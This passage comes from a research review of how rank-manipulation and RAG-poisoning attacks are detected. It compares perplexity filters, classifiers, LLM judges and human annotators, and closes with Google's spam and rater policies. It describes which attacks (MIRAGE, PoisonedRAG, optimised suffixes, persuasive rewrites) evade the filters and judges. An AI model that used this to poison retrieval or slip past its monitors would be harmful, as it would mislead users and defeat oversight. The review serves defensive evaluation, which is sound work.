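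The same pattern appears with a much cruder edit. *EmoRAG* (2025) studies emoticons scattered through documents. A BERT classifier trained to spot them reached 99.22% accuracy, but *EmoRAG* notes that it covers only one class of special characters and that training a separate model for each class would take a lot of resources.

### Filtering a real list of results

Accuracy on paired passages treats a missed attack and a wrongly flagged original as equally bad. A search engine cares about the results its users see, so Chen and colleagues also measured what each filter did to them. They used the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, which measures how near the top the first relevant document appears. For each query, the reciprocal rank is 1 divided by that document's position, and MRR is the average over all queries Q:

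MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rank.

MRR@10 counts a query as 0 if the first ten results include nothing relevant. If the first relevant document is at position 1 for one query, 4 for another and 15 for a third, MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 0.42.

Each test query had up to 1,000 candidate passages from the fast first stage, and at most three of them were perturbed. The filter deleted every passage it flagged, and the neural ranker sorted the rest. Chen and colleagues assumed that passages would still reach the candidate list after being perturbed, which a real attacker could not be sure of.

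| Condition | MRR@10 | Relevant passages deleted per query |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 0.392 | – |
| Attack, no filter | 0.360 | – |
| Attack, spamicity filter | 0.122 | 0.74 |
| Attack, perplexity filter | 0.273 | 0.31 |
| Attack, acceptability filter | 0.304 | 0.26 |
| Attack, RoBERTa with query | 0.345 | 0.13 |
| Attack, RoBERTa without query | 0.384 | 0.02 |

The attack lowered MRR@10 by 0.032. The acceptability filter lowered it by a further 0.056 and the spamicity filter by a further 0.238, so the defences did more damage than the attack. They did so because they deleted relevant passages. The acceptability filter deleted roughly a quarter of them, about as many as its false-positive rate would predict, which suggests that it has no particular bias against relevant passages.

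Chen and colleagues then chose new thresholds to give the highest MRR on a separate set of queries. The best settings left the filters almost inactive. The perplexity filter, for example, used a threshold of 472 and caught 1.18% of the perturbed passages. With these thresholds, MRR@10 returned to about 0.36, the same as with no filter.

Only the classifiers that ignored the query improved the results. With a stricter cutoff, the BERT version reached 0.386, recovering about four-fifths of the loss from the attack. Adding the query made RoBERTa more accurate on paired passages (99.4% against 98.0%) but worse as a filter, with an MRR@10 below the unfiltered list's. Chen and colleagues argue that perturbed passages contain text made to look relevant, so a classifier that compares passage and query learns to treat a good match as a sign of perturbation and deletes the passages that answer the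 question.

### How often a flag is right

The ranked-list test also supplies measured rates for the problem that most flags are wrong when perturbed documents are rare. If a share π of the documents are perturbed, and a filter catches a share t of them and wrongly flags a share f of the originals, the share of its flags that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

If three of 1,000 candidate passages are perturbed, the acceptability filter catches 72.4% of the perturbed ones, or 2.2 on average. It also flags 26.4% of the 997 originals, or about 263. Only about 0.8% of its 265 flags are therefore correct, compared with 0.3% for passages picked at random.

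| Filter | Perturbed passages caught | Originals flagged | Flags per 1,000 candidates | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 46.9% | 30.3% | 304 | 0.5% |
| Perplexity | 49.3% | 26.2% | 263 | 0.6% |
| Acceptability | 72.4% | 26.4% | 265 | 0.8% |
| RoBERTa without query | 97.7% | 1.6% | 19 | 16% |
| RoBERTa with query | 99.2% | 0.8% | 11 | 27% |

The acceptability filter wrongly flags more than one in four of the originals. For half of its flags to be correct at its present catch rate, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 460 (0.2%). Even for the best classifier in the table, which is more than 99% accurate, nearly three in four flags are wrong.

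The rate of three in 1,000 came from the design of the experiment, and real attacks may be much rarer. *EmoRAG* puts perturbed texts at less than one in 100,000 in its setting. A detector with an accuracy of 99.22% would have a false-positive rate of 0.78% if its errors were spread evenly. If one text in 100,000 were perturbed, that detector would flag about 780 unperturbed texts for each perturbed one it caught.

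These calculations apply to a filter that deletes pages on its own. A flag that only sends a page to a second, more careful check can be useful even if it is usually wrong, as long as that check is practical to run on every flagged page.

### EMPRA: automatic scores beside human readers

Chen and colleagues' benchmark has no human judgements, so it can't show which automatic test comes closest to what readers notice. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) make this comparison on a much smaller scale in *EMPRA*. Their own attack, also called EMPRA, inserts a generated sentence. They ran it and seven other attacks on the same 32 MS MARCO passages, some from positions 51 to 100 and some from the bottom of the list.

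The two annotators were a graduate student and an undergraduate, neither in computer science. Bigdeli and colleagues first trained them with a written guide and a quiz, using invented examples of suspicious text that did not imitate any particular attack. The annotators then judged the passages in random order without knowing which had been edited. For each passage, they saw the query, marked whether the passage looked natural and trustworthy for that query, and rated the passage's fluency from 1 to 5.

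| Passages | Perplexity | Grammarly score | Acceptability | Judged natural | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 35.1 | 83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 53.4 | 87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 3.66 |
| EMPRA | 35.3 | 79 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 3.27 |
| AttChain | 37.6 | 82 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 3.33 |
| IDEM | 39.3 | 80 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 3.28 |
| PRADA | 126.2 | 52 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 3.17 |
| Query placed at the start | 45.0 | 75 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 3.19 |
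| PAT | 50.0 | 77 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 2.97 |
| Brittle-BERT | 115.0 | 71 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 2.83 |

(For the GPT-4 rewrite, the researchers simply asked the model to make the passage rank higher while keeping its content.)

The annotators agreed moderately well on naturalness, with kappas between 0.50 and 0.74. They judged EMPRA's passages natural 17 percentage points less often than the originals. The interval for that gap runs from about −3 to 37 points, given 64 labels per group and the same correction for agreement as in the earlier experiments. PRADA's gap was 23 points, with an interval from about 3 to 44, which nearly matches the 24 points in the IDEM paper.

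The annotators and the automatic tests agree on which attacks rank highest and lowest. Brittle-BERT ranks last with the annotators and the acceptability classifier. Among the attacks, the GPT-4 rewrite ranks first with the annotators, Grammarly and the acceptability classifier.

The tests disagree most about PRADA. It has the worst perplexity and the worst Grammarly score of any attack, but the annotators ranked it fifth of eight, ahead of PAT and of passages that open with the query. Perplexity also ranks the GPT-4 rewrite sixth, although the annotators found it the most natural. GPT-4 tends to swap plain words for fancier ones. In one of the paper's examples, "will increase" becomes "will see a notable escalation". Readers can accept that wording even though a language model finds it harder to predict.

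### How closely the orderings match

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are n items without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Bigdeli and colleagues don't report such correlations, but their table has the scores needed to calculate them. So does an earlier version of the paper (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which doesn't include AttChain. The automatic scores for the other seven attacks and the originals are identical in both versions, so the passages are presumably the same. The human scores differ, so each version reports a separate round of annotation. This is the closest the ranking literature comes to showing the same perturbed documents to two panels, although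 Bigdeli and colleagues don't say in either version whether the annotators were different people.

The table shows how well each automatic score agrees with people's ranking of the attacks by naturalness. In the 2026 round, for example, the squared differences between the perplexity and human ranks of the seven shared attacks add up to 36, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 216/336, or 0.36.

| Automatic score | 2024 round, seven attacks | 2026 round, same seven | 2026 round, all eight |
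|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Grammarly score | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Acceptability | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The acceptability score agreed well with the annotators in both rounds, but perplexity did not in either. Grammarly's ranking matched the annotators' perfectly in the 2024 round, but the correlation fell to 0.71 in the other round. The correlation between the two human rounds is also 0.71, so the acceptability score predicted each round's order better than the other round did.

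With eight attacks, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with seven about 0.79. Grammarly's 0.75 is barely significant. The correlations also compare averages for whole attack methods, so a score can rank eight methods correctly and still be poor at detecting edits to a particular page, as the acceptability filter's 26% false-positive rate shows.

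### The same passages, judged twice

The originals changed more between the rounds than most of the attacks did.

| Passages | Judged natural, 2024 | Judged natural, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| IDEM | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| EMPRA | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| PAT | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Query placed at the start | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Brittle-BERT | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| PRADA | 0.42 | 0.52 |

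In 2024, the annotators judged documents altered by four of the attacks natural more often than the originals, and Bigdeli and colleagues concluded that these attacks could avoid making readers suspicious. In 2026, the altered documents scored below the originals for every attack.

The average of the accuracy on originals and the accuracy on perturbed passages shows the same pattern. It rose from about 52% to about 80% for Brittle-BERT and from 54% to about 62% for PRADA. The 2024 annotators could barely tell a passage that opened with gibberish from an ordinary one. Their kappas for fluency were mostly close to zero, while the 2026 kappas were between 0.39 and 0.62.

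The question had also changed, from whether a passage appeared manipulated in 2024 to whether it looked natural and trustworthy in 2026, with awkward insertions and redundant content listed as warning signs. The 2026 annotators also reviewed their ratings at the end. Training, wording and review may each have contributed, and the experiment can't separate them. But the change shows that a finding of imperceptibility can depend on how well the researchers prepared two annotators, even when the texts stay the same.

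### One page that passes

One example from the 2026 version shows that the automatic tests can all miss the same problem. The query is "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?", and the original passage, ranked 91st, describes what the vitamins contain and why pregnant women need more of certain nutrients. Bigdeli and colleagues report perplexity, acceptability and logical consistency. To measure consistency, a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another estimates how far the perturbed passage still supports the original.

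| Version | New rank | Perplexity | Acceptable to the classifier | Logical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91 | 19.2 | yes | – |
| PRADA | 49 | 100.5 | no | 98.6% |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 33 | 49.7 | yes | 99.4% |
| AttChain | 2 | 17.3 | yes | 38.9% |
| IDEM | 2 | 18.4 | yes | 97.2% |
| EMPRA | 1 | 17.6 | yes | 99.1% |

The perplexity and acceptability tests both catch PRADA, which changed "vitamins and minerals" to "vitamins and metallurgical", but the logical consistency test misses it. Of the three, only the logical consistency test catches AttChain, which deleted part of the original text.

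IDEM's version passes all three tests. It begins "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins", so a parent who had typed the query would first read a claim about children that the original passage never makes. The consistency score stays high because the original text follows word for word. The perplexity is slightly lower than the original's, and the classifier accepts the page.

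## Language models as judges of manipulated text

A reader of IDEM's opening line about prenatal vitamins might wonder why anyone had written it. Perplexity, spamicity and acceptability scores can't capture that doubt, because they measure wording and not purpose. Several papers from 2026 instead use a large language model to judge whether a text looks manipulated.

A one-word answer sorts texts into only two groups, so some researchers use the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next token. They compute

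score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" has 0.78, the score is 0.025. The model would answer "No", but the text still ranks above one that scores 0.001. The researcher can set the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1.

Researchers use language models to judge two different things: whether a text reads naturally, and whether somebody wrote it to influence a ranking. PRADA's "constitution monarchy" reads badly but shows no sign of an attempt to rank higher, whereas an advertising line such as "outshines the competition" reads perfectly well and is plainly such an attempt. A judge that answers one question correctly can therefore be useless for the other.

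### Three signals in GEO-Bench

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of the question about influence. It covers generative engine optimisation, which means editing content so that a search or shopping system built on a language model shows it more prominently. In the main experiment, a language model reads up to ten descriptions at once and ranks them. The texts come from five datasets and are mostly short product descriptions, with a few web pages, news stories and debate articles. Each of the 729 items is the target once, and only its description changes.

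Nimase and colleagues compare 15 editing methods using three signals:

- The word list flags any text that contains one of 24 words or 54 phrases, such as "best" or "top choice".
- The perplexity ratio divides the edited text's perplexity by the original's, so a value above 1 means that the edit made the text less predictable.
- The judge, a model called Qwen2.5-14B, answers the question "Is this description manipulative toward a ranking system?", and its score is the share of probability on "Yes".

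The instructions to the judge blur the two questions a little by telling it to count garbled strings of words as a sign of manipulation, along with appeals to the AI and exaggerated claims that don't inform a buyer.

In the table, a gain of 1 means the target moved from last place to first, so a gain of 0.125 in a list of ten is a rise of about one place. Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold so that it flags 6% of the originals, about the same share as the word list does.

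| Edit | Average gain | Word list flags | Perplexity ratio | Judge's AUROC | Judge flags | Gain left after judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS suffix | 0.013 | 3% | 8.97 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.000 |
| StealthRank suffix | 0.031 | 54% | 4.32 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.000 |
| RAF suffix | 0.026 | 21% | 1.56 | 0.90 | 55% | −0.002 |
| TAP, Llama as writer | 0.179 | 44% | 0.77 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.074 |
| TAP, Qwen as writer | 0.177 | 43% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.136 |
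| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 74% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 31% | 0.108 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 19% | 0.83 | 0.96 | 74% | 0.021 |
| Authoritative | 0.083 | 31% | 0.86 | 0.72 | 10% | 0.078 |

(The three suffixes are strings of tokens that a program optimised using the ranker's internals; the STS figures cover only 30 targets. TAP has a language model write many sales sentences and keeps the one that the ranker likes best. In the last three rows, GPT-4o mini rewrote the whole description. Statistics adds figures, Authoritative adopts a confident tone, and Content Improvement combines several styles.)

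Perplexity exposes the optimised suffixes but no other important manipulation. Both versions of TAP and the six most effective rewrites have ratios below 1, so a filter for high perplexity would be less likely to flag the edited text than the original. Three of the four weakest rewrites have ratios only slightly above 1 (1.04, 1.05 and 1.24), and they hardly change the ranking.

The word list and the judge give nearly opposite results on two rewrites. The list flags 74% of the Content Improvement edits and the judge flags 31%, while for Statistics the figures are 19% and 74%. Content Improvement combines every persuasive style, so its edits will probably include a listed word, but they can still read like ordinary product copy. Statistics adds invented figures, which need none of the listed words. Nimase and colleagues don't explain why the judge flags these edits so often. The list also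 contains everyday words such as "first" and "must". It flagged 20% of the original documents in the dataset with web pages, news and debate articles, so it would be a poor filter for the web.

GPT-4o mini also produced rewrites that only improved the fluency or simplified the language. The judge's AUROC was 0.47 for both, about the same as guessing, so it doesn't simply react to text that a language model has rewritten. Which model writes the text may still matter. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, flagged 60% of TAP's edits when Llama wrote them but only 22% when Qwen2.5-14B itself did. That could mean a model is more lenient towards its own style, but this is a single comparison.

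### A high AUROC with most edits passing

The judge has an AUROC of 0.91 on Content Improvement but misses 69% of its edits. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all unedited pages, while a filter needs a threshold that flags few of them. Thresholds with a false-positive rate below 6% contribute at most 0.06 to the AUROC, so a judge could catch no edits at a 6% false-positive rate and still have an AUROC of 0.94.

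A made-up set of scores reproduces both published figures. Suppose 87 of 100 originals score close to 0, and the other 13, which have a promotional tone, score high. Of 100 edited texts, 31 score above every original, and 69 score between the two groups of originals. The probability that a random edited text outscores a random original is then 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.87, or 0.91. To flag only six originals, the threshold must fall among the 13 high-scoring ones, so the filter catches the 31 highest-scoring edited texts and misses the other 69. A threshold that allowed 13% false positives would catch all 100 edited texts.

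The way GEO-Bench computes the two figures probably widens the gap. Nimase and colleagues calculate the AUROC separately for each of the five datasets and average the results, but they use one threshold for all five. At a 5% setting, that threshold flags 17% of the originals in STSData, a set of three product catalogues, and none of the 399 originals in Ragroll, the largest dataset. The catalogues raise the threshold, so edited Ragroll descriptions can pass even if they score well above every Ragroll original.

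The share of edits a filter flags doesn't show how much protection it gives. Flagging 31% of the Content Improvement edits removes only 14% of their gain, because most of the flagged edits hadn't helped their target. More than 90% of the targets that Content Improvement moved to first place pass the filter. Nimase and colleagues write that the judge detects every effective method, but they set the threshold for detection at an AUROC of 0.70, and Authoritative barely exceeds it at 0.72.

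Combining the judge with the word list helps. When the two together are allowed to flag about 10% of the originals, Content Improvement's gain falls to 0.015, but TAP with Qwen as the writer still keeps 0.081 of its 0.177 gain.

### A threshold that didn't transfer

Nimase and colleagues also set a threshold on four datasets, aiming to flag 5% of originals, and applied it to the fifth, holding out each dataset in turn. The average share of originals flagged in the held-out datasets was 10.4%. It was 0% on both Ragroll and the dataset with web pages, but 43% on STSData.

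That 43% is 13 of 30 descriptions, so the exact rate is uncertain. It is high because this judge gives STSData's originals unusually high scores. When the calibration set includes them, they account for most of the permitted false positives and keep the threshold high. Without them, the threshold drops until the false-positive rate on the other four datasets reaches 5%, and it then falls below the scores of nearly half the STSData originals. Users of the filter could discover this only by collecting unedited STSData texts and scoring them. Li and colleagues' perplexity filter exceeded its intended false-positive rate in a similar way.

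Nimase and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one judge, one prompt and no human annotators, and that no attacker had optimised its text to get past the judge, so the detection rates may be too high. Language models that grade relevance have already given high scores to passages containing foreign sentences.

### The same edits under another judge

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence on judges and prompts. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, scores a text from 0 to 1 on each of five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, comparison with rivals, and a story that leads to a verdict. In practice, the formula that combines the scores flags a text when its highest score reaches 0.8. Yu and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation data, aiming for a 1% false positive rate, and measured 1.2% on the test texts.

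They tried the judge on four rewriting styles that GEO-Bench also covers, again with GPT-4o mini doing the rewriting, but on Amazon listings.

| Rewrite | GEO-Bench: AUROC | GEO-Bench: flagged at 6% | Yu and colleagues: AUROC | Yu and colleagues: flagged at about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 0.98 | 76% | 0.98 | 70% |
| Added citations | 0.93 | 63% | 0.95 | 13% |
| Added statistics | 0.96 | 74% | 0.75 | 3% |
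| Authoritative tone | 0.72 | 10% | 0.69 | 2% |

The AUROCs agree closely except for added statistics. Citation edits are also well separated but rarely flagged, with an AUROC of 0.95 and only 13% crossing the strict threshold.

The disagreement about whether invented statistics count as manipulation probably comes from the judges' instructions. Yu and colleagues show their judge examples of ordinary facts that should get a low score, such as "4.3 stars, 500 ratings", and don't ask it whether a claim is true. An invented figure looks much like one of those facts. The GEO-Bench prompt has no such examples, but the two sets of texts also differ, which may explain part of the disagreement.

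Yu and colleagues measured this sensitivity to wording. When they scored texts with five wordings of the prompt, the AUROC stayed between 0.946 and 0.994, but only 71.7% of the texts got the same verdict from all five. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o changed the verdict for only 1.1% of texts, but both models come from the same family. GPT-4o mini had written the attacks, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

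In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues added long arguments and fake reviews to the end of a text. The judge detected 90% of the arguments and 96% of the reviews overall, but only 50% and 77% when the text was an MS MARCO passage instead of a product listing. They suggest that detection was lower because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch.

At first, flagging long texts did nearly as well as the judge, with an AUROC of 0.988, because the attacked texts had a median length of 4,444 characters and the unmanipulated ones 1,240. After Yu and colleagues cut the attacked texts to an ordinary length, the length rule was no better than guessing, while the judge's AUROC was still between 0.82 and 0.96. At the strict threshold, however, the judge stopped few of the shortened attacks that still worked.

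### Manipulation or machine writing

A judge may also confuse manipulation with machine writing, since language models now write much of the manipulated text. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, built a set of texts to separate the two. It contains web pages from before October 2022, versions that a language model polished without trying to raise their ranking, articles that a language model wrote from a summary, and versions edited with eight optimisation methods, one of which was editing by hand.

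Chu and colleagues asked several models directly whether each of 962 test texts had been optimised in this way. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of edited texts it flags. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.776 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.771. A program that always answered "yes" would score 0.770, because 63% of the test texts were edited.

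The F1 score makes these models look worse than they are. Their accuracy was about 75%, against 63% for always answering "yes". The published accuracy, F1 and gap between groups fit only one set of counts for each model:

| Unedited texts | Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged | Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people, including polished versions | 0 of 240 | 7 of 240 |
| Written by a language model | 31 of 120 | 42 of 120 |

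Gemini and Haiku both flag machine-written text far more often than human text, even when nobody has tried to make it rank. Polishing a human text triggers them rarely, if at all. This bias also helps attackers. Gemini caught 98.7% of the texts from one openly promotional method but only 3.7% of the texts that people had edited by hand, and Haiku caught 98.7% and 7.4%.

Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing that does not take ranking into account, reached an F1 of 0.876, almost the best of the existing tools. But it flagged machine-written controls 77 percentage points more often than human ones. Chu and colleagues trained a small classifier on pairs of texts so that its score would rise when a text was optimised and stay the same when it was only polished. This raised the F1 from 0.862 to 0.944 and cut the gap in false positives between machine-written and human controls from 26 points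 to 11.

Light edits were hard for the models too. Gemini caught 15% and Haiku 27% of the texts from a method that changes only a small part of the page. This is the closest evidence on word substitution, because none of these papers tested a judge on a near-synonym attack like PRADA. PRADA adds no sales talk, so a judge that checks for persuasion would have little to find. It might still detect the odd synonyms if prompted to assess naturalness.

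### Ranking attacks against each other

*MIRAGE*, an attack paper by Chen, He and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to judge naturalness. (This is a different group from the one behind IDEM.) The attack plants a rewritten document containing a false claim where a question-answering system will fetch it. To measure stealth, the researchers gave the model the documents from all seven attacks in their comparison, without saying which attack had produced which, and had it rank them by fluency and coherence. An attack's "Stealthiness Rank" is its average position in that ranking, where 7 is the best.

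Such a rank can't show whether anyone would detect the attack. If all seven documents were gibberish, one would still rank first. Adding an attack that produces worse text raises the ranks of the others, even though their texts stay the same. In the MIRAGE comparison, three of the attacks produce obviously damaged text and mostly take the bottom places. The other four share the remaining places, which average 5.5, and MIRAGE's score of 5.64 on biomedical documents is close to that.

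The comparison also appears to include no unedited documents. The ranks 1 to 7 add up to 28, and so do the seven published average ranks in five of the six experiments, apart from rounding. An unedited document could have been included only if it had come first every time. The ranks therefore don't show how far any attack falls short of ordinary text.

In a detection test from the same paper, GPT-4o mini classified the biomedical documents as poisoned or benign and never labeled a benign one as poisoned.

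| Attack | Stealthiness Rank | Poisoned documents caught |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5.79 | 1.1% |
| PARADOX | 5.67 | 0.6% |
| MIRAGE | 5.64 | 2.6% |
| Prompt injection | 4.67 | 27.6% |
| Corpus poisoning | 2.31 | 86.4% |
| DIGA | 2.08 | 100% |
| GCG | 1.85 | 100% |

The two columns put the attacks in nearly the same order, so the ranks carry some information here. But only the second column shows that the top three attacks almost always escape detection and the bottom two never do. A reader who saw only the ranks couldn't tell whether 5.64 meant a detection rate of 3% or 60%.

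The 2.6% figure comes from a yes-or-no answer, which amounts to an uncalibrated fixed threshold. The judge produced no false positives, so this threshold was probably very strict. The judge might separate MIRAGE's documents from benign ones much better at a false-positive rate of a few percent, but the paper doesn't report its AUROC.

### Checks against human annotators

Chen and colleagues write that human auditors also can't distinguish MIRAGE's documents from benign text. But the human labels they report alongside their main results concern whether the attacks changed the system's answers, not whether the documents looked natural. Yu and colleagues used no human subjects, and in Chu and colleagues' study people wrote some of the edits but didn't judge the finished texts. Nobody seems to have shown the same rank-manipulated documents to both a language model and a panel of readers.

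The closest comparison is in *Is it my preference?* (2026), which studies attacks on the memory of AI agents. A language model reviewed the security of 10 comments on posts and 25 descriptions of software tools. Two people relabelled all 35 texts, and a third settled their disagreements. The model matched the final labels on 90% of the comments (kappa 0.80) and 88% of the tool descriptions (kappa 0.69). The two people matched each other on 90% of the comments (kappa 0.80) and 92% of the tool descriptions (kappa 0.78). This is encouraging, but 88% is only 22 of 25 descriptions, which is compatible with a true agreement anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The texts were also security risks rather than pages edited to rank higher.

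Models do worse at judging naturalness, even in ordinary text. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a test of whether a model may replace human annotators, based on whether it agrees with the rest of a panel about as well as each member does. On 1,600 summaries with three annotators, three of the six models, including GPT-4o, passed against all three annotators for coherence. For fluency, none of the six passed against any annotator, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.16 and 0.43.

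One comparison indirectly suggests that people and models notice different things. PoisonedRAG places a search query in front of the text it plants. Qian's annotators flagged more than half of PoisonedRAG's documents, while GPT-4o mini caught 1.1% in the MIRAGE paper. The two studies used different documents and instructions, so the gap can't be attributed to the judge alone.

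## The anti-spam review of a working search engine

When researchers report a low detection rate for perturbed documents, they are usually suggesting that a search engine would miss them too. Search engines publish their spam rules, though not the software that enforces them, and most of the rules have little to do with how a text reads. Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* describes spam as imitating the signs of a high-quality page without being one.

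### The practices Google forbids

Google's current policies name sixteen practices. The table covers eight of them and adds what a program would need in order to detect each one. (The last column is an inference from Google's definitions.)

| Practice | What it means | What a detector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | Filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate rankings | The text |
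| Hidden text | Adding text for search engines that visitors can't easily see, such as white words on a white background | The text and the layout |
| Cloaking | Showing search engines one page and visitors another | Both versions |
| Link spam | Creating links mainly to raise a ranking | The links, and any payment behind them |
| Scraping | Republishing other sites' content with little or nothing added | The source |
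| Scaled content abuse | Generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings | Many pages from the same source |
| Expired domain abuse | Buying a lapsed web address and using its reputation to rank content of little value | The address's history |
| Site reputation abuse | Placing outside content on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking | Who wrote the content, and why the site hosts it |

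Only keyword stuffing suits a test based on the text alone. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced the last three policies in the table, all of which depend on facts outside the page.

Google's example of keyword stuffing is about 58 words long, the length of an average MS MARCO passage. The phrase "app store credit" occurs four times, counting one plural, and once more in a different order. The example's sentences are mostly grammatical, so a grammar checker would find little wrong, but counting how often each word occurs would reveal the repetition. Google doesn't ban repetition in itself. A list of phone numbers, for instance, breaks the rule only if it lacks "substantial added value".

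### Where word substitution fits

The sixteen practices do not include replacing words on one's own page with near-synonyms to suit a ranker. Google mentions synonyms twice, under scraping and scaled content abuse, both times referring to people who copy text and swap words to disguise the copy. Google's general definition of spam would still cover PRADA's edits, because their only purpose is a higher rank, and Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects.

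Wu and colleagues could edit any document in MS MARCO. On the real web, an attacker has to control the page first, and the rule that applies depends on how they got control:

- If they copied the page from another site, it is scraping.
- If they broke into somebody else's site, it is hacked content. Google's description of that practice includes subtle changes to existing pages.
- If they own the page, only the general definition applies.

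The text doesn't show which of these happened. The last case is also hard to tell from ordinary editing, because a site owner who changes "keeps" to "lasts" to match the word searchers use makes the same edit an attacker would. Under Google's definition, the difference is whether the change deceives or manipulates.

### SpamBrain and manual actions

Google enforces its policies mostly with software that runs all the time, including SpamBrain, which it describes as an AI-based spam-prevention system. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's 2021 Web Spam Report* (2022), the system dates from 2018, but Google did not use the name in public until that report. Google claimed that it had identified about six times as many spam sites as before and had cut gibberish spam on hosting platforms by 75%. Nobody outside Google can check either figure, and the sixfold rise could come from better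 detection or from more spam. Only the second figure concerns the quality of the writing, and gibberish is much easier to detect than a few odd synonyms.

Google's ranking uses signals from the whole site as well as from the page, according to a November 2024 entry in its *Latest documentation updates*. Its spam policies add that Google generally assumes a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. The same perturbed document could therefore do well on a respected site and badly on a poor one, an effect that experiments on isolated MS MARCO texts can't measure.

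People also review some sites and can take a manual action, which lowers pages in the results or removes them. Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its service for people who run websites, and the owner can ask for reconsideration. In 2013, Google published videos explaining the manual actions it took at the time. Search Engine Roundtable's *All Of Google's Manual Actions For Search Spam* (2013) lists the videos' subjects, which include cloaking, hidden text, keyword stuffing, thin content, unnatural links and spam posted by users.

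Google's site reputation policy contains the most detailed account of what a reviewer considers. Google says it reviews sites by hand under this policy only on "rare occasions". Reviewers check whether the page's design matches the rest of the site, whether its quality falls below the site's usual standard, who claims to have written it, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. A clumsy sentence would count against the page only if it compared poorly with the site's other pages.

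Google applies this policy differently by region, so the same page can be penalized in Canada but not in France. Outside the European Economic Area, Google may take manual action against the offending pages. Inside it, Google may instead rank that part of the site on its own merits.

### What Google asks its quality raters

Google also has people rate search results using its *General Guidelines* (2025), a manual of more than 180 pages dated 11 September 2025. Raters score Page Quality, from Lowest to Highest, and Needs Met, which measures how well a result serves the person who typed the query.

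To rate quality, a rater opens the page, explores the site around it and works out why the page exists. A page with a harmful or deceptive purpose gets the Lowest rating however well it reads. Raters then check for harm, untrustworthiness and spam before judging how well the page achieves its purpose. They also look into authors, and Google gives the example of searching online for a recipe writer's cooking credentials.

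A page gets the Lowest rating if it is gibberish or makes no sense, and an otherwise readable page containing "constitution monarchy" is far from that. Google also warns that a single page on an unfamiliar site may seem odd until the rater has looked around the site. The annotators in the ranking experiments could not do this, which may be one reason they found some of the original documents suspicious.

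One of the manual's examples of a Lowest page resembles the output of a bad substitution attack. An article about the praying mantis starts calling the insects "praying mollies" and then "praying mollusks", and denies that poisonous snakes exist. The sentences are grammatical, so an acceptability classifier might well pass them. Google rates the page Lowest because its false and odd statements make it untrustworthy "no matter how this content was created".

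Raters should also look up important claims as time allows, especially on health, money and other topics where errors can do harm. IDEM's line about prenatal vitamins passed three automatic tests, but it makes a medical claim that a rater would have good reason to check.

The manual deals with replaced words most directly in its advice on copied text. Google calls text "copied with minimal alteration" when someone has changed a few words or replaced one word with another throughout. To find the source, a rater should search for a phrase from the page in quotation marks, avoiding phrases with suspicious words that may have replaced the originals.

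Searching for exact phrases from a page can reveal that it was copied, even if every substitution reads perfectly. Suppose a site copies a passage and changes 7.8% of the words, the share that PRADA changes in passages. If the changes fall at random, an eight-word phrase has a 0.922⁸, or 52%, chance of surviving intact. A rater who searches for three separate phrases would find at least one intact about 89% of the time. The method fails if the attacker edited their own page, because there is no other copy to find.

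### What the ratings do

Google uses ratings mostly to measure whether its search system works. In a typical test, it shows a rater two sets of results side by side, one from the current system and one from a proposed improvement. Google tells raters that no single rating can directly move a page or site up or down in the results, since people could never rate every page on the web. Search Engine Roundtable reported in May 2026 that John Mueller of Google had said the rater guidelines were "not a guide for search ranking".

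The ratings may still affect rankings indirectly. A score can help to train a model that ranks millions of pages without directly changing the rank of the page it describes. Hobo Web, the site of a consultant in search engine optimisation (the trade of raising pages' rankings), examined a court opinion from the US government's antitrust case against Google and reports that Google trains two of its ranking models partly on raters' scores. This is one consultant's reading, but it is compatible with Google's statement that ratings supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results.

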